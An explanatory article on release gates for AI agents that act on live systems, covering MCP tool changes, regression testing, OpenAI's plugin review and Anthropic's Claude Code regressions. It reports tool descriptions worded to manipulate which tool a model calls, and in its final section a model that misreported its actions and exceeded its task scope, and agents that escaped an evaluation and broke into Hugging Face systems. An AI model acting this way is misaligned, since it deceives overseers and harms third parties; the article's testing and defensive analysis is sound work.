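# Release gates for AI agents that act on production systems: testing changes to models, prompts and tools

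## What is released when an agent can act on production systems?

A release gate is a check whose result determines whether a new version of a piece of software may go into use. For ordinary programs, the practice is old and mostly automatic. A developer changes the code, a server runs the tests, and a failed test stops the change. The practice fits AI agents less well because their behavior depends on more than the code their developers wrote, and some of what it depends on belongs to other companies. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools (functions that other programs offer) and acting on their results. When the tools issue refunds, alter databases or deploy software, the agent acts on production systems, the live systems that hold customers' money and data.

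### The path of a tool call

In an invented example, a shop's support agent can call a tool named `create_refund`, which takes two inputs, `order_id` and `amount`. A customer who paid $180 for an order sends back one item, worth $30, and asks for a refund.

The model cannot pay anyone directly, because it only takes in and produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the model emits a structured request and other code runs the operation. The software between the model and the tools is called the harness.

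Engineers use "harness" in two senses, both defined in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An evaluation harness is the infrastructure that runs tests by handing out tasks, recording the steps and grading the results. An agent harness is the system that lets a model act as an agent. From here on, "harness" means only the agent harness, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tool calls, handles retries and keeps session state. "Test environment" means the stand-in systems and data against which engineers test an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some products use "harness" for everything except the model, while a narrower usage treats the prompt and tool descriptions separately as "scaffolding". The narrower usage suits a discussion of releases better because different people tend to change the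 prompt, the tools and the loop that runs them.

Before the customer writes to request a refund, the harness gets a list of tools from each tool server, a program that offers tools. Each tool has a descriptor, which contains a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The schema specifies, in machine-readable form, which fields a call may contain and which are required. The harness puts the descriptors into the model's context with the prompt and the customer's message. The model cannot see the code behind a tool, so it has to rely on the descriptor alone.

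From this text the model produces the name `create_refund` and the arguments order 4417 and amount 30. The harness can then compare the arguments with the schema, refuse a tool that company policy forbids, or hold the call until a member of staff approves it. Whoever built the harness largely decides how much of this happens. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard that many agents use to reach their tools. It requires the server to validate inputs and control access, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) only recommends that the agent's side ask for confirmation before sensitive operations.

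The harness then sends the call. On the server, a handler, the code that carries out the call, instructs the payment system to move $30. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model either writes to the customer or calls another tool. If the handler rejects the arguments, the harness should pass the error text to the model, which can correct the call and try again. OpenAI's *function calling* describes much the same loop for OpenAI's models.

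The tool call that the harness sends to the server contains a name and arguments. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that it does not identify the descriptor the model read or the handler that will run. The handler is chosen later, and a wait for approval, a retry or a new deployment can happen in between.

### How MCP lists tools and announces changes

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) describe an architecture in which the application that contains the agent runs one client for each server. Each server is a separate program, on the same machine or a remote one. They found 13,555 GitHub repositories that implement a server with the Python development kit alone. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main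 development kits when it released the current version of the standard on 28 July 2026.

A client requests the list of tools with `tools/list`. Each entry in the reply has a name, a description and an input schema. It may also have a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations about the tool's behaviour, which the client must treat as untrusted unless it trusts the server. The format has no field for the tool's version, and the version number in each request is the protocol's. Two releases of `create_refund` can therefore look identical to the client.

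The list may change over time and may also depend on the caller's credentials. For example, a server can show `create_refund` only to callers who are allowed to make refunds. A client can find out about a change in two ways.

The client can request the tool list again. Each list comes with a period, in milliseconds, during which the client may treat it as fresh; the specification's example is 300,000, or five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this period as a hint and allows the server to change its tools before it ends. The official Python client stores lists for the full period by default, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation. A model can therefore work from a tool descriptor that is minutes out of date even when every component follows the rules. Long lists arrive in pages, and the protocol does not guarantee that the pages are consistent with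 one another, so a client that reads them while the tools are changing may end up with duplicate or missing entries.

The other way is a notification. The July 2026 version made these notices opt-in, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. The client has to open a stream and request news of the tool list, and under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) the server must not send any kind of notice that the client did not request. If a client loses its connection to a local server process, it must subscribe again. Servers that have declared support for the feature are then advised, but not required, to announce changes. The notice contains only the fact that the list has changed, so the client must fetch the new list and compare it with the old one to learn what is different. Some clients may ignore the notices altogether, and users of the code editor Cursor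 complained in the forum thread *MCP* that it did so during a session.

None of these mechanisms covers a tool whose handler changes while its descriptor stays the same. The tool list hasn't changed, so the server has nothing to announce. The next version of the Model Context Protocol, targeted for 30 March 2027 in the roadmap, probably won't change this much, because the draft keeps the same mechanism.

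### Five parts and several owners

Anyone who puts the refund agent into service releases at least five things at once. The owners and changes below are examples from the invented shop.

| Part | In the refund agent | Likely owner | A change that leaves the agent's code as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads messages and chooses calls | An AI company | The company puts a newer model behind the same name |
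| Prompt | Standing instructions, including the refund policy | The support department | A manager rewords the rule on partial refunds |
| Harness | The loop that runs calls and retries them | A software vendor | The vendor's update shortens the wait before a retry |
| Tool surface | `create_refund` and every other tool, with descriptors, defaults, permissions and effects | A payments company | An input becomes optional |
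| Permissions | The credentials under which the calls run | The security team | An administrator extends access from one country's orders to all orders |

This split in ownership is common. Figma, Supabase and Honeycomb all run MCP servers for their own products, so an agent that uses one depends on tools that the agent's developers do not control. The model's provider can also own handlers. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, web search and some other tools run on Anthropic's machines, while customer-defined tools run in the customer's application. The parts also overlap, because an MCP server may choose which tools to list based on the caller's credentials. An administrator who changes a permission can therefore add a tool to the model's context or remove one.

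Five is the minimum, because some agents also keep a long-term memory between sessions or hand work to other agents that have their own models and prompts. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 355 papers and treats the integrated agent as the software under development, partly because a change to a prompt, a model or an interface can affect behaviour that its developers had already accepted. It also describes how Anthropic updated Claude Research, a system in which several agents search for information in parallel. Because an update could reach agents halfway through a task, the team ran the old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic gradually. For agents with long tasks, a release is therefore a period when two versions run at once.

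### A refund tool with a new default

Suppose the payments company now publishes a new version of `create_refund` in which `amount` is optional. If a call omits it, the handler refunds the full value of the order. The company made this change because many refunds are for whole orders and the shorter call saves work.

By the usual standards of software compatibility, the change is safe, because every call that was valid before is still valid and has the same effect. An engineer who replays last month's successful refunds against the new version will see no difference, because the change only affects calls that used to fail. When the model left out the amount under the old version, it got an error and sent the call again with $30 filled in. The new version responds to the same mistake by paying out $180, which is $150 too much, and returning a success message.

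The slip may also become more common, because the descriptor no longer marks the amount as required. For a few minutes after the update, the harness may still hold the old descriptor while the new handler is already running. An incomplete call will then go through unless the harness checks arguments against its stored schema. With the new descriptor and the old handler, an incomplete call only produces an error.

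Real tools change in this way, and rolling back to an older version can be the more dangerous change. Kim and Kang found that a call to GitHub's MCP server that gives only a new repository's name requests a public repository under version 1.3 but a private one under version 1.4.

The baseline is the agent the shop now uses, with all five parts and `amount` compulsory. The candidate is the proposed replacement, which differs only in the new tool. The shop's engineers give both the same $30 return in a test environment with a stand-in payment system. If the baseline refunds $30 and the candidate refunds $180, they have found a regression, meaning that the candidate fails at something the baseline did acceptably. Based on that finding, the release gate blocks the candidate. Testing `create_refund` on its own would not have revealed the problem, because the tool works as documented.

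This assumes the shop has a candidate to test. If the payments company updates its server directly, the new default reaches the live agent at once, and the shop's gate doesn't run unless someone notices the change.

The gate also needs an oracle to decide whether a test run passed. The oracle can be a rule, a record of effects, a human or another model. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the systems. An agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Anthropic gives a hypothetical refund test that requires, among other things, a refund call with an amount of at most $100 and a refund record with the status "processed". The shop's new default would pass the second check, because the status is "processed" whether the sum was $30 or $180. The first check has no amount to inspect,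 so its result depends on how the programmer handled a missing field. An oracle that compares the money paid with the money owed catches the error regardless of the first check's result.

### What can fail, and where the cause may lie

Four classes of failure matter most for agents that act on live systems:

- Authorisation failures are actions that the agent had no right to take, such as a refund on an order outside its remit.
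- State failures leave the systems acted upon in the wrong condition, often because the agent worked from a mistaken or outdated picture of them, and the $180 refund is one of these.
- Injection failures occur when the agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads, for instance in a customer's message or a tool's result.
- Duplicate effects arise when one intended action happens twice, as when a refund succeeds, the reply gets lost, and the harness sends the call again.

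Engineers cannot tell the cause of a failure from its class. The $180 refund may come from the tool contract, which specifies how the tool behaves. The new default is documented and works as described, but it is wrong for this shop. The harness may have dropped the amount on the way to the server, or the model may have left out an amount that was clear from the customer's message. The oracle may also be wrong, if the customer in the test data had returned the whole order and $180 was the right refund. Taraghi and colleagues trace faults in MCP-based systems to the development kits, the models or the server code. Engineers at a release gate also have to consider whether their own tests are wrong.

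## How does a change to a tool change what an agent does?

When the payments company made the refund amount optional, it changed both the descriptor that the model reads and the handler that moves the money. Either can also change alone. A new descriptor changes the text the model uses to choose its call, while a new handler changes what the same call does. A supplier can also add or withdraw a tool without changing the others, which affects which tools the model can choose and combine. Releases often mix these changes, but engineers have to distinguish them because a check that catches a new descriptor can completely miss a new handler.

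### The wording of a descriptor

Faghih, Wang and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured how much a tool's description matters when nothing else differs (*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, 2025). They took 258 cases from a public function-calling benchmark, each with one user request and one suitable tool. They added a second tool that did exactly the same thing, edited its description, and recorded which of the two the model called correctly. Because models tend to favour the first tool in a list, they ran each case in both orders, for 516 cases in total.

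The single addition with the largest effect was a sentence saying that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and that the model should call it whenever possible. With that sentence, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8 to 1. Combining several edits raised both ratios above 11 to 1.

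Both models are old, so these ratios don't indicate how strongly a current model would react. The differences between models are more useful for planning a release. Stating that the function "is maintained" led GPT-4.1 to use the edited tool nearly five times as often as the original, but made almost no difference with Qwen2.5-7B. A team that has tested a descriptor with one model therefore needs to test it again when the model changes.

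The added sentence did little harm in the experiment, because either tool would do the job. GPT-4.1 still used at least one of them correctly in 78.9% of cases, against 81.0% when both had the original description. Tools in production often overlap without being interchangeable. Suppose the shop's agent can also call `issue_store_credit`, and the supplier of that tool adds a boastful sentence to its description. The agent may start giving credit to customers who are owed money, although nobody has touched `create_refund`, and a test that offers the model only the refund tool will still pass. (An attacker can plant instructions in the same text.)

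A misleading description can also make an agent use a tool badly when no other tool competes with it. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one of office work in banking, consulting and law, the other of long workflows across software applications. Every task had 12 altered versions, each of which removed, added or falsified information in one place: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work, or the description of the tools and their interfaces. A second model and the benchmarks' own software checked the versions to try to ensure that each task remained solvable. Average scores fell by 22% on the office tasks and 26% on the workflows.

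Xu and colleagues broke the tool edits down further for one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High:

| Edit to the tools | Number of edits | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 |
| Change the list of values an input accepts | 6 | 16.7 |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 |
| Add a tool that does not exist | 23 | 4.3 |

One of the replaced descriptions falsely stated that a file-reading tool could open only certain types of file. Xu and colleagues suggest that such edits do more damage than removing a tool because the misdescribed tool still runs and returns no error, so the model gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. A missing tool is easy to notice and sometimes easy to work around. Even when the model succeeded with a false description, it used on average about 98,000 more tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

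The ranking is weak evidence. With 19 edits, a fall of 21.1 points is a net loss of four tasks, and a fall of 5.3 points is a net loss of one. Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the model attempted each altered task only once and the groups contain different tasks. In the five models with a full breakdown, changes to procedures did the most damage on the office tasks, and changes to the user's request did the most on the workflows, so tool edits were not the most harmful in either.

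The explanation has somewhat better support than the ranking. Xu and colleagues read 30 failed runs by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks that it had completed before the alteration. Of these runs, 27 contained no remark that a value or answer might be wrong, and none contained any suspicion that someone had altered the model's instructions, context or tools. The failures followed several kinds of alteration, so they show a general lack of suspicion rather than one specific to tools. A gate that relies on the agent to report a bad descriptor will probably miss it.

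### The same call with a different effect

Xu and colleagues falsified tool descriptions without changing the tools. A software update can cause the same mismatch by changing a tool's handler but not its description.

In four cases, including GitHub's changed default for new repositories, Kim and Kang sent the same call to an older and a newer official release of an MCP server. They recorded the resulting requests and effects locally, so the tests created nothing on the live GitHub or Azure services.

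| Server | Versions | The call | Older version | Newer version | Did the relevant descriptor change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 | Create a repository, visibility omitted | Public | Private | Yes |
| Azure | 2.0.0-beta.31 and beta.32 | Create a cloud resource, network setting omitted | Public network access on | Public network access off | Yes |
| Git | 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18 | Pass an argument that Git can read as an option | Creates a file | Refuses | No |
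| DBHub | 0.22.2 and 0.22.6 | Write to a database in read-only mode | Changes the database | Refuses | No |

GitHub (2026) published version 1.4.0 on 17 June. According to the change summary, GitHub wanted to reduce the risk that agents would create public repositories by accident. It changed the default in the code and the descriptor at the same time. The old text for the field was "Whether repo should be private", and GitHub added that the repository is private if the caller omits the field. When Kim and Kang's call asked for a private repository, both versions requested one. The change affected only calls that omitted the field.

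The Azure change followed the same pattern. The older version switched public network access on, while the newer one added an input for it that defaults to off. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of calls. An engineer who compares the old and new descriptors of either server will at least see that something has changed and can then test calls that omit the field.

The same comparison finds no change to the descriptors in the Git and DBHub cases. The older Git server could treat an argument as an option to the Git program, which then wrote a file to disk. The patched version rejected the argument in all three paired runs. DBHub, which connects agents to databases, has a read-only mode that the older version failed to enforce for the command in the test. The newer version refused the command in all five runs. Both updates fixed security faults, and developers have little reason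 to edit a descriptor when making such a fix.

Comparing descriptors therefore cannot find such a change. A gate that approves a tool by storing a fingerprint of its descriptor would treat the faulty and repaired Git servers as identical. If an operator later rolled back to the faulty version, perhaps to avoid an unrelated bug, the fingerprint would still match. A call already waiting for approval when the version changes can have the same problem.

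Engineers have to find a changed handler by running it and recording its effects, or by reading its code. Kim and Kang partly automated the reading. For one operation on each of the four servers, they wrote rules that work out from the source code what a particular call would do. The rules handled 29 of 32 releases without adjustment. In the other three, all from DBHub, the developers had moved the relevant code, and the analysis flagged the releases for human review. Kim and Kang chose the releases around known changes, so the 29 successes don't show how well the method would work on an arbitrary update. The method also needs the source code, which the customer of a remote server may not have.

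A handler also affects the agent through its reply. The tianpan.co blog post *Contract Tests for LLM Tool Surfaces* describes a supplier that renamed a field in its replies from `items` to `results`. An ordinary program would probably have crashed, but the agent produced a confident answer with two-thirds of the rows missing. The engineers learned of the fault three days later from a customer. Their tests had kept passing because they used replies stored before the change, and such tests cannot reveal a change in the live handler. The post names no company and offers no logs, so it illustrates the failure without showing how common it is.

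### More tools and fewer tools

The set of tools available to an agent can also change, as it has on GitHub's server. In January, GitHub (2026) announced a tool for checking the progress of jobs users have given its coding agent. Three months earlier, GitHub (2025) had merged several tools for reviewing proposed code changes into one, `pull_request_review_write`, with a `method` input to select the operation. It expected the merger to simplify configuration and make the model's reasoning clearer.

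Merging tools this way can unintentionally change controls in the harness. Suppose a harness requires staff approval whenever the model calls a tool that submits a review. After the merger, the old tool name no longer exists, and a rule that uses the new name covers either every review operation or none of them, unless the harness also checks `method`. Engineers who update only the descriptor may therefore remove an approval step or add one to operations that previously ran without it.

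In the AgentPerturb results, adding or removing a tool lowered Hunyuan-3-High's score by only about five points. That figure may understate the effect of adding a real tool, because the added tools were fake. One of them, `zip_folder`, had a plausible interface but no implementation. A mistaken call to a working tool can have an effect, and the agent can also start using the new tool in place of an older one.

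The Maryland experiment better shows how adding a working tool can affect an agent's choices. Before editing any descriptions, Faghih and colleagues offered each model two identical tools with identical descriptions. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. At least for those models, listing a duplicate above an older tool could have diverted most of the older tool's calls. A gate should therefore test the candidate with the whole tool list that the live agent will see, in the order the harness presents it.

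Removing a tool may not prevent an action, because the agent may reach the same goal with another tool. In a benchmark, that counts as success. But if a shop removed `create_refund` to stop refunds and the agent then sent the money through a general payment tool, the shop would count it as a failure.

New combinations of tools are harder to test. The payments company might add `update_payout_account`, which changes the bank account that receives a customer's refunds. Even if the new tool worked correctly and `create_refund` were unchanged, the agent could now redirect a refund and then pay it. Only a test that offers both tools could show whether it ever does. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Faghih and colleagues measured combinations like this, so the size of the risk is unknown.

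### How often tools change

The best available count comes from the public MCP registry, where developers publish servers for others to install. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared each server's successive versions by their descriptions, software packages, and the addresses of any remote copies.

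Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. Kraishan calls a change silent when the server's description or destination changes but its identifiers stay the same, and 40.6% of the servers had made at least one silent change. More worrying for anyone who relies on a remote server, 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping their name in the registry. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine migrations, but an installed client receives no notice of the move, and nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover.

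Kraishan's figures, including the 40.6%, could overstate or understate how often tools change what they do. A rewritten description counts as a silent change even if the developer only corrected a typing error, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. The descriptions also cover whole servers, and the registry stores no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records, so the census cannot count new tool descriptors or new handlers. Most of the servers are obscure, with a median of one GitHub star, and the servers that companies depend on may behave differently.

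Kraishan also scanned the servers' code for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. However, one person checked a sample of the scanner's warnings and judged only 56% of them correct (a pooled precision of 0.56), so it would be unwise to treat a silent change as a sign that a server is insecure. The counts of changed servers don't depend on the scanner or the labelling, because they come from comparing registry records.

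Tools may change more often now that AI systems can rewrite them too. In *AT-AT* (2026), Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues at Netflix describe a coding agent that reads records of past runs, looks for recurring failures, and edits the tools' descriptions and, with permission, their code. It does not change the agents that use the tools. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a study of 856 tools on MCP servers that found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions.

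They tested the method on benchmark customer-service tasks that the coding agent had not seen, running each task 30 times. Completion of the telecoms tasks rose from 29.5% to 36.8%, a larger increase than chance would readily explain (p = 0.003). Part of the gain may have come from more useful tool replies. For example, one original tool returned a customer's data use and limit, so the model had to calculate how much was left. The rewritten tool also returned that amount. A version of the method that could edit only tool descriptions reached 31.2%, but it also received its records in a different form, so the editing restriction may not explain the whole difference.

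The other results show that a rewrite meant to help an agent can make it worse, which is why these rewrites need a gate. Retail completion slipped from 77.0% to 74.7%, a difference that could be noise. DRAFT, a rival method that Netflix's researchers adapted to work from the same records, cut telecoms completion from 29.5% to 25.6%, a statistically significant drop. In a separate trial with five models, AT-AT's edits left average telecoms completion roughly unchanged, at 40.7% against 41.4% before. The supplier of a shared tool cannot assume that an edit that helps one customer's agent will help the others.

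Ravichandran and colleagues also rewrote the descriptions on three of Netflix's production MCP servers, in a sandbox. On one server, the agent passed 8 of 11 unseen tasks, up from 6. On another, it passed 8 of 10 both before and after the rewrite and made fewer calls afterward, but the score for the content of its answers fell from 88.3% to 80.0%. With so few tasks, neither difference is strong evidence.

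The coding agent's edits must first pass a check that the files still parse or compile and that nothing outside the permitted files has changed. An edit that made the refund amount optional would pass this check. Ravichandran and colleagues tested only one round of rewriting and write that continual rewriting will require guarantees against regression and drift as the edits accumulate.

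## How do organisations decide whether a change may ship?

Netflix's check that edited files still compile is an early step in what can be a much longer procedure. The full procedure has six stages: a static comparison of tools and permissions, tests against the baseline, human approval, shadow running, release to a small share of traffic, and automatic rollback. This list combines several sources, including AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which recommends four of the stages to its customers. The other two, the static comparison and the gradual release, come from rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own products.

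AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* advises companies that build agents and grades teams on five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, a team tests once on easy cases, approves changes by email or chat, and rolls back by hand to an untested older copy. The fourth level includes shadow running for every significant release and rollback triggered by live measurements. The document doesn't report how many companies follow this advice, and it recommends AWS's own evaluation products for part of the work.

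### From comparing files to serving customers

The first stage is static, meaning that the agent does not run. A program compares the tools, descriptors, input schemas and permissions of the baseline and the candidate, and reports every difference. For the shop's refund agent, it would report that `amount` is no longer a required input. The same two versions always produce the same report, so a team can base firm rules on it. One rule might block any candidate with a new permission until the security team approves it.

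The candidate then attempts tasks that the baseline can already do. AWS arranges tests in four layers. Unit tests check one component, such as the refund handler, and integration tests check that several components work together. End-to-end tests give the whole agent a task. The fourth layer is shadow running. The $180 refund appears only when the whole agent runs. AWS advises teams to keep their test data, prompts and scoring rules under version control and to update them as the agent changes. If the test data isn't updated, the agent can keep passing while customers encounter failures that the tests don't cover. An agent may also pass a test once and fail it the next time, so the team has to decide how many times to run each test.

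AWS recommends that low-risk changes go through automated gates and that subject experts and business owners review high-risk ones. It warns against using one process for all changes. A full board review delays small edits, while a cursory one lets through changes that give the agent more autonomy. Sorting changes by risk can be difficult. The shop would probably classify the optional refund amount as low risk, because it is a small edit that breaks no existing call. A safer rule would set the level of review by what the tool can do, so that a person reviews any change to a tool that pays out money.

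In shadow running, the candidate receives copies of live requests while the baseline continues to serve customers, and engineers compare what the two versions do. This exposes the candidate to messages that no test author thought of. An agent that acts needs an extra precaution, because if the shadow copy could reach the real payment system, the customer would get two refunds. The shop can let the candidate read live orders, but it must send the candidate's refund calls to a stand-in that returns a plausible reply. From then on, the candidate is responding to partly simulated results, and the longer the task, the less engineers can learn from the comparison about what would have happened.

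Releasing the candidate to a small share of traffic removes that problem because the refunds are real. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 returns a day, and the new tool overpays one in 20 by $150. A full release would cost $15,000 on the first day. If the candidate handles only 2% of the returns, it would overpay about two out of 40, which would cost $300. The evidence would also be weaker, because on roughly one day in eight it would overpay none of the 40.

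Automatic rollback restores the baseline when a live measurement crosses a limit. AWS wants teams to prepare and rehearse rollbacks for prompts, tools, models and whole agents. Without rehearsal, teams may discover only during a real rollback that permissions are missing or that an old prompt no longer matches the tools. A rollback can also be dangerous if calls are still waiting for approval. Rollback restores only software, so the shop still has to recover the $300 from two customers, and the payments company's old server cannot be restored.

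### OpenAI's review of other companies' tools

OpenAI has the same problem as the shop, on a much larger scale. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, can install plugins whose tools run on outside developers' MCP servers, and the developers can change those tools at any time.

Under OpenAI's earlier policy, when a developer submitted a plugin, OpenAI stored the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas, and ChatGPT kept showing the model that stored version. In the developer-forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, OpenAI staff explained that the tool list was locked at submission but every call still went to the developer's live server. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, asked why a small edit to one description had not appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the edit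 needed a new draft version, scan, review and publication, although the developer could have replaced the code behind the tool without any review.

Developers complained mostly about the wait. In the thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one wrote that their app had been live for over two months and they still couldn't publish a simple bug fix. Another had waited almost two months to fix an interface fault unrelated to the tool definitions. A third said their first review took about two and a half months and ended in a mistaken rejection and a successful appeal. An OpenAI employee, posting as casey-chow, replied that the company had rebuilt its infrastructure to handle the number of submissions and had deliberately slowed publication in the meantime to reduce the risk of faults. The employee apologised for OpenAI's silence about this and said publication should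 now be much faster. A later poster still expected to wait three months for approval of a corrected version.

Delaying a change harms safety as well as the business, because it leaves users exposed to known faults. It also gives developers a reason to put changes where no review is needed, in this case the handler.

OpenAI has since relaxed the rule. It first exempted widgets, the small interfaces that plugins display in a conversation, as OpenAI's *Widget updates no longer require an update submission* announced. Changes to tools no longer need a new submission either. Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans each published server daily, and developers can request an extra scan after an update. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* sets out what happens to the differences:

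| What the scan finds | What ChatGPT's users get |
|---|---|
| A new tool | Nothing until the tool passes automated checks |
| A changed definition | The old definition until the new one passes |
| A deleted tool | The tool disappears at once |
| A changed handler with the same definition | The new behaviour, from the moment the developer deploys it |

The scan checks each tool separately, so one suspicious edit need not delay the others. A developer who thinks OpenAI was wrong to hold an edit can appeal to human reviewers, but automatic updates stop during the appeal. Moving to a different host requires a new plugin with a full review. The public MCP registry, by contrast, lets servers change hosts under the same name, and Kraishan found 370 cases of this.

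OpenAI's first review of a plugin includes tests of behaviour. Developers of plugins with tools must supply five cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not, along with a test account for the reviewers. They must also mark a tool as destructive if it can do something irreversible, even if only through a default value. After publication, OpenAI's routine checks concentrate on the definitions. OpenAI acknowledges that this leaves a gap, because it keeps a copy of the definition but not of the server's code, and server changes take effect before a scan can find or approve them. It tells developers to keep the server compatible with the published definition and to roll back any changes that break compatibility.

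An instruction to keep changes compatible would not help with the refund tool. The tool's new default breaks no existing call, so the payments company would have complied with the instruction.

Companies that connect their own choice of MCP server to a ChatGPT workspace still get a frozen snapshot of its tools. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, an administrator has to refresh the tool list and publish the update. The administrator sees the old and new versions of changed tools compared, and new tools are off by default. The customer therefore controls what the model sees, but administrators are not notified when a tool changes. An incompatible change may cause errors that reveal it, but a tool may keep working after a compatible change, such as an extra optional input, so nobody has a reason to check.

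### Three changes to Claude Code

A company can also misjudge changes to parts that it owns. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic described three such mistakes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The faults were in a setting, the harness and the prompt. The underlying models and the API had not changed.

| Change | In service | Models affected | What Anthropic's tests had shown |
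|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results, much less delay |
| Clear old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No fault |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No regression in several weeks |

Anthropic made the first change because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had correctly measured how much quality the lower setting would lose, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable, but users disagreed. The company added notices and made the control more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and it eventually reversed what it called "the wrong tradeoff". More tests would not have prevented this mistake, because the company was willing to give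 up too much quality for speed.

The second change introduced a bug in the harness. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit or tool call. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper. The cached copy is gone after an idle hour, so resuming a long session is expensive. The engineers therefore decided to drop the old reasoning once, when such a session resumed, but the harness kept dropping it on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current reasoning was dropped. As the agent worked, it had less and less record of the reasons for its actions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

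This change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displays reasoning and hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. Finding the cause took more than a week. This is probably the most instructive of the three cases for agents that act on production systems. A refund agent, for example, may wait hours for a manager's approval, and tests that start every task afresh will never check what the harness does after the wait.

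The third change was a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 was wordy. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. The original tests had left out the kind of work that suffered. Anthropic does not report how many runs the 3% figure is based on.

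The first two periods overlapped, the third began six days after the second ended, and each change affected a different part of the traffic. Together the changes looked like a general, erratic decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, though the symptoms she reported fit the three causes. Some users doubted Anthropic's explanation that it cleared old reasoning to reduce delay, and suspected it wanted to save money. One reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had reversed that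 change.

Anthropic then began requiring a broad set of evaluations, run separately on each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions). Engineers continue to test the effect of individual lines. An instruction meant for one model should reach only that model, and more staff will use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have. Anthropic also promised a broader set of tests, a soak period (a wait during which problems can surface) and a gradual rollout for any change that might trade away intelligence.

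The last rule depends on someone recognising in advance that a change might affect quality, and Anthropic's engineers regarded the second change as an efficiency improvement. Unless the company applies the rule widely, a change with a similar bug could still skip the gradual rollout. Anthropic has also only promised to follow these rules, and its account includes no later results that would show whether they work.

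### A model that did not pass

The clearest recent case of a gate stopping a model release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without asking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either scope or communication.

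Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the candidate had, however, become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described the balance between the two as difficult, since the persistence that helps an agent overcome obstacles can also lead it to exceed its limits. A gate that averaged all the scores could have let the improvement hide the regression.

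OpenAI had published results for the previous release from one scope test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI built the test after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also compared the two models in a simulation, similar to shadow running, of more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

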